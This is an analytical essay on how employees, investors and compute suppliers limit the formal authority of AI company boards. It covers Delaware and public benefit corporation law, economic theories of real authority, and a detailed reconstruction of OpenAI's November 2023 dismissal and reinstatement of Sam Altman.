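# Boards and real power in AI companies: how employees, investors and compute suppliers limit formal authority

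## What a board may decide, and what it needs for the decision to hold

Company law puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large transactions and can stop a product. At companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some boards are also supposed to hold the company to a public mission, if necessary at the expense of profit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a nonprofit's board control of its business for this reason.

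Whether such a board can do its job depends on both its formal authority and its real power, which people easily confuse. *Formal authority* is a person's or body's right to decide under law, a charter, bylaws or a contract. *Real power* is the ability to determine what happens, whoever holds that right. The two usually go together, so people rarely notice the difference until a board makes a decision that the people it depends on refuse to accept. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Commenting on that case, the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that its lawyers often remind themselves not to confuse legal control with actual power.

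### Who chooses directors, and how directors dismiss a chief executive

Much of the American law on this subject is Delaware law. Technology start-ups often register in Delaware, and its courts have more than a century of experience with company disputes. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the company themselves, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any or all directors without giving a reason.

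A charter can change this by reserving certain board seats for one class of shares. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. A company's largest investors therefore may not control its board.

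A nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware applies the same rules to it, with "members" in place of stockholders, but lets its charter set different ones. In many nonprofits, nobody outside the board has a vote, so the directors choose their own successors. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, wrote that OpenAI's backers therefore could not vote the directors out, although they could have in a conventional company.

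A few directors can be enough to dismiss a chief executive. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers hold their posts, and the board fills vacancies unless the bylaws provide otherwise. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors can meet and three of them can carry the vote. Without a meeting, every director must consent in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block the decision by declining to sign. In either case, the board doesn't need the agreement of any employee, investor or supplier unless the company has given one of them that right. Removing the chief executive from the board is a separate step, which the Delaware Code leaves to shareholders, or to the members of a nonprofit.

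The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, but not, for example, the power to change the bylaws. A safety committee can therefore have nearly as much formal authority as the full board.

### Whose interests the directors must serve

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. These duties hold in every corporate form, but whose benefit the directors must serve varies by form, which matters a lot when a board wants to give up revenue for safety.

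Directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Such a board can delay a dangerous product on the ground that an accident would ruin the company, but it would find it much harder to defend a permanent loss accepted purely for the sake of people outside the company.

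Delaware courts judge a nonprofit's directors by standards they developed for business corporations, even though a nonprofit exists for its mission and nobody owns a claim on its profits. The law is less clear on how far directors may put the mission ahead of everyone else's interests once the nonprofit controls a business with investors. OpenAI's charter declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that a board may legally favour humanity to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees, but no court had ruled on the dismissal.

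In 2013, Delaware created a form between these two, the *public benefit corporation* (PBC). It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* treats a balancing decision as satisfying the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

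No court tested that protection until July 2026. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), stockholders challenged a financing deal approved by the board of MPower Financing, a PBC. They relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, which requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because pursuing price alone conflicts with their statutory duty to balance competing interests. It did not decide whether judges should still review such sales more strictly than other decisions, because the stockholders had not pleaded enough to overcome the statutory protection in any case. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) adds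 that the court suggested the board's special committee would have passed the stricter review.

The PBC form gives a safety-minded board room to accept less money, but it does very little to make directors do so. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless the charter or bylaws require publication. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion. The people best placed to enforce the mission are therefore investors with a lot of money at stake, who may not be the most willing to give up profit.

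### Why directors often follow the executives

A board can dismiss a chief executive with a few votes, and courts will rarely second-guess a careful decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why the holder of such rights may still decide little. They distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call "real authority". In their account, real authority comes from information, so it is one kind of real power. Their examples include a board and its management.

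The model has a principal (here the board) and an agent (the executives), who face several projects that look alike at first. One project is best for the company and one is best for the executives, and these may or may not be the same. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to choose blindly. Each side puts effort into finding out which project is which, and succeeds with some probability. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it prefers and overrules the executives where necessary. If only the executives succeed, they recommend the project they prefer, and the board rationally approves it, because the proposal is better on average than doing nothing and a blind choice could be worse.

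Before the cost of its own investigations, the board can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *E* is the board's chance of being informed, *e* is the executives' chance, *B* is the value to the company of the board's favourite project, and *α* is the fraction of that value which the company gets, on average, from the executives' favourite. Take a board that meets a few times a year. Let *B* be 100, *α* 0.6, *E* 0.2 and *e* 0.9. The directors know enough to choose for themselves in 20% of cases. In 72% (0.8 × 0.9) they approve what the executives bring them, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough and nothing happens. The expected value is 20 + 43.2, or about 63. This board holds the legal right in every single case and settles the matter in one out of five.

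If a board investigates more, its executives will probably show less initiative, because executives who expect to lose more arguments have less reason to work proposals out. Raising *E* to 0.5 would increase the expected value to 77 if the executives carried on as before. But if their own chance of success drops to, say, 0.56, the total is only about 67, and the board must still subtract the cost of the extra investigation. A board may therefore sensibly stop well short of knowing everything.

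Several circumstances give a subordinate still more real authority. A superior may have too many matters to examine any of them properly. Decisions may also be urgent, and Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up having to approve the annual report. When superiors are divided, the subordinate may be able to play one against another. And when the superior's and subordinate's aims differ enough, the subordinate does better by keeping quiet, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A board meant to restrain its executives will therefore tend to get the least information from them on the matters where it disagrees with them most.

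This is a model, and Aghion and Tirole concede that systematic evidence is hard to come by because real authority is hard to measure. The more important limit here is that an informed superior always gets her way in the model. The basic version gives the subordinate no option to quit, because the superior's choice never leaves him worse off than having no project. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting enters once the superior's preferred project can impose a substantial loss on the subordinate. A dismissal that wipes out much of the value of the employees' shares is such a case. Directors could therefore be fully informed about their chief executive and still find that their decision does not hold.

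### Power from what a company cannot replace

That failure can be explained by what the company needs and who can take it away. Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* that access to a critical resource can be a better source of power than ownership. Economists had earlier attributed power to ownership, because whoever owns the machines or patents decides who may use them. A *critical resource* is something the company cannot replace in time, such as its researchers, cash, computing capacity or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

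Their reasons are that power from access depends more on the person making the right investment than power from ownership does, and that ownership can weaken the incentive to specialise. An engineer who is given access to a company's system for training models gains little power from access alone. If she spends three years learning how the system behaves and why earlier attempts failed, the company can hardly do without her. A shareholder, by contrast, has a vote whether or not he learns how the system works.

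*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes a case at the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and key executives and important clients went with him. The investors had the legal right to cut his pay, but colleagues and clients had grown used to working with Saatchi and were much less productive without him, which tied them more closely to him than to the firm. The case shows that the organisation people actually work in can have different boundaries from the company that shareholders own, though one anecdote cannot show how often this happens.

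Rajan and Zingales think that a board in this position has usually acted too late. The agency's directors should have considered years earlier who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that fewer relationships depended on one man. They also recommend shares that employees receive only if they stay. Such shares would tie staff to an AI company, but they would also give staff a direct financial reason to fight any decision that lowers the share price, including one in favour of safety.

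A group can hold a critical resource without using it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave, which he calls *exit*, or stay to complain and press for change, which he calls *voice*. Voice is often easy to ignore when the speakers have nowhere else to go, but it becomes hard to ignore when it comes with an *exit threat*, a believable threat by staff, funders or partners to leave or withdraw if a decision stands. An open letter in which most of a company's engineers promise to resign combines voice with an exit threat. Such a threat can succeed without anybody leaving, so the number of departures will understate the power behind it.

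These theories answer different questions. Aghion and Tirole can explain why a board, without any conflict or threat, approves a product launch that it would have stopped had it known more. Rajan and Zingales explain why a board with both the information and the votes can still lose to someone who has no vote. Neither pair explains much about why an unhappy research team writes a memo one year and resigns the next. Hirschman explains that shift, partly through his third term, loyalty, which keeps people arguing inside an organisation they could leave.

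### Staff, capital and computing capacity

An AI developer depends above all on specialist staff, capital and computing capacity. It can lose each of them at a different speed.

Staff can leave the fastest. An officer of a Delaware corporation may resign at any time on written notice, and most American employees can also quit at any time. Unvested shares discourage people from leaving, though a rival with enough money can make up the loss. Replacing one good researcher may take months, and replacing most of a research group at once is harder because newcomers cannot ask their predecessors what went wrong in the last training run. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that if the talent pool walks out, "it calls the whole enterprise into question".

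Pressure from investors usually takes effect more slowly. Investors cannot ordinarily reclaim money the company has already received, and whether they can withhold money they have promised depends on the terms of each deal. They can nearly always refuse to invest again. A developer with two years' spending in the bank can do without their support for some time, but one that must raise money this quarter cannot. New investors may replace them, but will want to know why the previous ones stopped.

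Computing capacity is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. A *compute partner* is a cloud or chip company that supplies a developer's computing capacity and often also invests in the developer. It has the technical ability to cut off access within hours. Its contract may forbid this, but a developer whose product has stopped working may not be able to wait for a court. To switch, the developer would need another supplier with enough suitable chips to spare, and engineers to adapt the software. Building new data centres would take even longer. Confino, a reporter, judged that in 2023 Microsoft's ability to withhold computing was an "even bigger trump card" against OpenAI's board than investors' ability to withhold money. His article does not describe Microsoft threatening to do so.

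The three resources also depend on each other. Rajan and Zingales thought in 2001 that easy finance had made physical assets less of an obstacle to people who wanted to leave, because a team could raise money and buy the same equipment. This is only partly true of AI research. Researchers who resign have no right to take the model weights, and they cannot train a comparable model without an enormous number of chips. Most of them need a company that already has the chips. If a compute partner offers to hire the entire staff, their threat to leave together becomes much more credible.

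## OpenAI, November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

In November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's compute partner and largest investor, then offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to join him. Within five days of the dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign, Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

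Much of the first-hand evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. He accuses Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, so their accounts deserve more weight than the anonymous reports of 2023. But they were recalling events from years before, and some had money or a reputation at stake. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers chose many of the documents. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of them, calls the latest exhibits a partial record selected to support his claims.

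### Four votes out of six

The nonprofit's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove a director, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The majority could reportedly do this by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, Altman, who was himself a director, could have forced a meeting by refusing to sign the consent.

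The board had also shrunk. The investor Reid Hoffman left in January 2023, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis in March and the former congressman Will Hurd in July, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. These three outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, which Sutskever provided.

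According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever told lawyers in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Hoffman had left the board, citing possible conflicts with his other AI investments, and Hurd had left to run for president. Neither was trying to weaken Altman, but their departures made his dismissal possible.

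### How the directors built their case

Toner testified that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point for the decision, Global News reported. After several conversations, either D'Angelo or the three outside directors together asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo, which alleged on its first page that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to know about these concerns and thought dismissal was appropriate. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

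He sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

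In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board learns little from executives whose aims differ from its own. OpenAI's directors learned more because two senior people brought them new information without going through the chief executive, but nobody had checked much of it. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

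Another section of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to pass an internal safety review. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought of the matter, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, he said he didn't know. He had suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

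This doesn't make the accusations false. Toner and McCauley had sat on the board for years and had complaints of their own. The Verge Today (2026) reported Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever added materially to concerns the board already had about deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes.

Several of the people involved also had personal reasons to fall out, which gives some support to the view that a personal quarrel played a part in the decision. In October 2023 Altman reportedly reduced Sutskever's role. That month Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Two days after the dismissal, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that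 Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*).

### What the directors said, and what others concluded

The board announced on 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The statement, quoted by the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, also mentioned a "deliberative review process". The directors gave no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI told employees over the weekend that the reason was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance or anything related to financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices.

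Toner gave examples in an interview six months after the dismissal. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and of giving it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. At the trial, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

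Altman disputes the charge of deception. He has described ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology. He says the board had discussed a chat product for months, although he acknowledges that he probably didn't email the directors about ChatGPT's release. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying, misleading or deceiving them, he disagreed with their assessments.

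The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the board that took over after the dispute. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman had caused the dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

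Together, the two findings mean that the directors were free either to dismiss Altman or to keep him. They don't settle whether he misled the board, though people have read them as clearing him. The committee that oversaw the review included Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever had no reason to doubt their independence, but told the lawyers that he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

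The accounts differ most visibly on safety. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Yet Sutskever's memo had a section on a safety review, and Toner later complained of being given false information about safety processes. These accounts can both be correct, because a director may have no opinion on whether a particular model is dangerous and still conclude that she cannot rely on the chief executive's reports about how the company checks it. Toner also had limited confidence in the checks themselves. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner described the internal safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

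David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued at the trial that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misrepresented the need for one, even if the model proved safe. Musk's side paid Schizer, and he was assuming facts that its lawyers still had to prove. But his reasoning explains why distrust would matter so much to these directors. They were supposed to put a mission ahead of profit and met only occasionally, so they could do little without reliable information from the company.

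Accounts of the board's procedure also conflict. The board's public statement referred to a deliberative review, and WilmerHale considered the statement an accurate account of the board's decision and reasons. But WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. The directors may have deliberated among themselves for weeks, but they had tested little of what they heard.

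### From Friday to Sunday

The four directors signed a document on 16 November and that evening told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday, 17 November, they told Altman of his dismissal and immediately announced it online. Murati had called Scott and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Brockman, the board's chair, had not known about the meeting, according to Fortune (2023). The directors removed him from the board but wanted to keep him as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did the leading researcher Jakub Pachocki and a handful of colleagues.

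Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were themselves calling employees about an "evil coup".

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ people who left OpenAI. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, offered to fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

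The directors were meanwhile considering a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever testified that Toner told her fellow directors about it on Saturday or Sunday, and that they then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner the most.

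Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. According to press reports in 2023, Amodei refused to negotiate, but Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders as excited about a merger, though worried about practical obstacles he could not specify. One may have been Microsoft's right to approve mergers under its 2019 agreement with OpenAI. The talks ended very quickly, and the board lost its best chance of finding experienced managers and researchers who did not depend on Altman.

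At a meeting during these days, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. A nonprofit whose mission is to make AI benefit humanity does not have to treat its company's survival as the goal. Sutskever accepted that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission in extreme hypothetical circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

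By Sunday Altman and Brockman were negotiating at OpenAI's offices, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap reportedly pressed for a new board, and Murati intended to rehire the two men. The directors refused to bring Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly declined the job. Shear said he would investigate the dismissal. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response to his appointment.

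### From Monday to Wednesday

Late on Sunday, before the stock market opened, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Fortune (2023) said the move would probably protect Microsoft's share price. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its investors had just seen the people behind the technology leave.

On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Some reports said about 700 of 770 employees had signed, others said 743 of 778 or 745 of 770, and Particle News gives roughly 738. The signature counts probably differ because people kept signing after the first reports appeared, and the staff totals may differ because people were joining and leaving. Support was between about 91% and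 97% by every count.

By now Nadella was publicly asking for changes in how OpenAI was run. "Surprises are bad," he said (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). At some point during the dispute, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Altman spent much of Tuesday texting Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had long sat on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky". Altman was willing to accept Summers to reach an agreement, and asked whether Microsoft could accept him too.

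Musk's lawyers present these messages as evidence of Microsoft's control over the nonprofit. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He was right about formal authority, because Microsoft had no board seat or vote. But the directors were negotiating with Altman, who checked his proposals with Microsoft first, and Microsoft had offered to hire him if the talks failed. A candidate Nadella rejected was therefore unlikely to join the board, although Summers joined over Smith's objection.

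OpenAI announced the settlement late on Tuesday, 21 November, California time (22 November on the East Coast). Altman would return as chief executive, and the board would consist of Taylor (a former co-chief executive of Salesforce), Summers and D'Angelo. The outgoing directors obtained some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

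### What moved the staff

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a *tender offer* that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In a tender offer, employees and early holders sell shares in a private company at a set price. These shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so such an offer may be employees' only chance for years to sell them. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal endangered the sale and, after his return, that it would go ahead.

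In messages that week, Lightcap told Altman and Nadella that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units, according to a report in The Information that Siegler quotes. Split equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each. The holdings were certainly not equal, and many employees must have owned far less, but losing even a small fraction of that average would be serious for most people.

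Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but that alone doesn't explain why they threatened to resign. An employee who quits normally forfeits unvested shares, and a mass resignation would have ruined the value of the vested ones. Staff who cared only about money would have done better to stay and complain, unless another employer had offered to make up the loss.

The timing also suggests that other motives mattered. Brockman, Pachocki and several researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott's email shows that many more employees were already talking that weekend about leaving. The obvious explanation is loyalty to Altman and Brockman, perhaps along with anger at an unexplained decision. Scott was not neutral, but he was writing to colleagues who needed accurate information, and the early resignations support his account.

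A purely financial account does not explain Sutskever's behaviour well. On Lightcap's figures his vested units were worth about $4 billion, yet he voted for the dismissal. He testified that on the following day he was not concerned about losing his equity. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, he said he had raised his concerns about Altman because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed". By Monday the dismissal was threatening to destroy the company, so the same fear can explain why he changed sides. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

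It is much harder to establish how many people signed under pressure. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. Once 745 of 770 people had signed, the remaining 25 or so were a small minority in a company Altman might return to at any moment. Nobody surveyed the signatories privately, so we can't tell from the letter how many would have left, how many wanted Altman back, or how many signed only to avoid standing out.

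Loyalty alone would probably have led some of OpenAI's best researchers to leave. That would have hurt the company badly, but a board with a respected successor and enough time might have survived it. Employees needed somewhere to go before almost the entire company could credibly threaten to leave within days. Neither loyalty nor fear of colleagues seems enough to explain a threat of that size and speed.

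### What Microsoft's offer changed

Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees a way to follow Altman without giving up the money. Scott said publicly that Microsoft would hire them and match their pay. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. GeekWire says this sum would have covered compensation and unvested equity, while Siegler's account refers more broadly to paying employees for their equity.

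Hiring the team would have been expensive for Microsoft, and Nadella testified that it was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if they went to a competitor. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI. This makes the offer believable, because Microsoft was protecting its own business, and the more seriously employees threatened to leave, the more reason it had to hire them.

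Microsoft had two advantages over other rich companies that might have matched the salaries. It already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and it ran the data centres in which OpenAI trained and operated its models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that three years earlier the company had relied on a single compute provider. Researchers could probably have continued much of their work at Microsoft, whereas at Google or a new start-up they would have had to start again in many respects.

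There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing capacity. In the messages from those days, its executives discuss jobs, the new subsidiary and the choice of directors. A cut-off would also have damaged Microsoft, because its own products relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that the investment had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. During the crisis he was trying to reassure customers that their services would continue. The directors may still have worried about a cut-off, but with no known threat, there is little evidence that this changed their minds. Microsoft's computing capacity mattered more by making its job offer attractive.

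The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. If they had accepted Toner's reasoning and let the company collapse, and its staff had then moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued under a for-profit company with no nonprofit board above it. A director worried about the speed or safety of AI development could reasonably consider that worse than Altman's return. This seems to me the offer's most powerful effect, because it worked even on directors willing to lose everything OpenAI owned.

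Without Microsoft's offer, the directors would have been in a stronger position than if any other cause of the reversal had been absent. The offer wouldn't have worked unless employees wanted to follow Altman, and without it investors would surely have funded a new company of his. But that company would have needed time to obtain chips and rebuild the technology, and the board could have used that time to explain itself and recruit.

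### Investors and the missing explanation

The other investors also had no vote, and they had fewer options than Microsoft. According to press reports, Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital pushed for Altman's return, and investors drew up a list of possible directors that included Taylor. Taylor became chair, so their lobbying may have shaped the settlement. They could also have refused to fund OpenAI in future, but this would have taken months to hurt the company, which had agreed a $10 billion investment that January.

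The investors could exert pressure most quickly through the tender offer. If Thrive cancelled it, or seemed likely to, the loss would fall on the employees. So the investors' money mattered in those five days mainly through its effect on employees. Without the employees' threat to resign, it is difficult to see how investors could have forced three directors out by Tuesday.

The directors helped their opponents by saying so little. They gave employees, customers and investors no example to support their accusation. Nadella testified that nobody gave him a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman could give their own account to anyone they could reach. Sutskever's fear of leaks and the board's dependence on confidential informants may explain the directors' caution. Publishing Murati's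 screenshots would have exposed her as a source just after they had appointed her interim chief executive.

A better explanation might have persuaded some of the staff, but it probably would not have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, but within two days she was working to bring Altman back. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed the letter on Monday. Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and still came to prefer his return to the likely alternative. Employees who read the same material might well have believed it and signed anyway.

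The board's silence can't have been enough on its own either, because boards often dismiss chief executives with a vague sentence about communication or strategy, and the decision usually stands. OpenAI's board gave a vague reason to employees who were unusually attached to Altman, expected to lose a lot of money, and soon had another employer willing to hire them all. I don't think any one of these conditions would have reversed the decision in five days. The employees' wish to have Altman back and the other employer's willingness to hire them all were almost enough in combination, and the tender offer and the silence made the reaction faster and more nearly unanimous.

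### Was the reversal a failure of oversight?

On one reading, OpenAI's safeguards failed the first time anyone used them. McCauley testified that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its directors concluded that they couldn't trust the chief executive and dismissed him, which WilmerHale later confirmed was within their discretion. The company's largest investor then offered him and his staff jobs, and the directors reversed their decision. If a board cannot dismiss a chief executive it distrusts, it is hard to believe that it could stop him from releasing a profitable model.

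Defenders of the reversal can point to the directors' conduct. The directors relied on second-hand accusations, heard no defence from Altman, and warned almost none of the people OpenAI depended on. They had not anticipated that the dismissal would destabilise the company, and within a day they were discussing a merger that would have handed its leadership to a competitor. Employees and investors had no legal right to overturn the dismissal. Threatening to resign was one of the few ways employees could object, and they had good reason to think the directors were about to destroy what they had built.

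Toner's remark about destruction matters to both readings. She was applying the mission literally, as a nonprofit director arguably should. But Foley & Lardner thought OpenAI's strong statements about its mission may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty to the organisation. A board prepared to sacrifice the company for humanity must explain convincingly how humanity would benefit, which these directors would have struggled to do with the staff on their way to Microsoft.

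The employees and Microsoft were right that the board had handled the dismissal badly, but this gives the second reading only limited support, because they forced the board to reverse itself without knowing the evidence against Altman. They could judge the procedure and the likely damage, but not whether Altman had misled the directors. Even if the directors had had perfect proof, the employees and Microsoft would have had the same interests, and the employees would still have had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Pressure of this kind may therefore reverse careful decisions as well as careless ones.

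Which reading is closer to the truth depends largely on whether Altman deceived the board about things it needed to know. Four former colleagues testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman denies it, and some of the written accusations were second-hand. I think the testimony shows that the directors had serious grounds for distrust. It does not show that they had to dismiss him that week, and the decision to act so quickly was entirely theirs.

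### What the directors were left with

Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever also lost his seat, then left the company in May 2024 and announced his own firm, Safe Superintelligence. He kept his shares, and in 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). D'Angelo was the only one of the four to remain a director, and he was still on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in May 2026.

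Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged the settlement nearly ideal for the company. Microsoft had kept its partner, its licence and Altman without paying $25 billion. However, a week later Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, reported that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors.

The investigation that the old directors had secured ended in March 2024, and the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Altman rejoined the board at the same time, along with three new directors. Nadella had suggested one of them, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, in the messages of 21 November.

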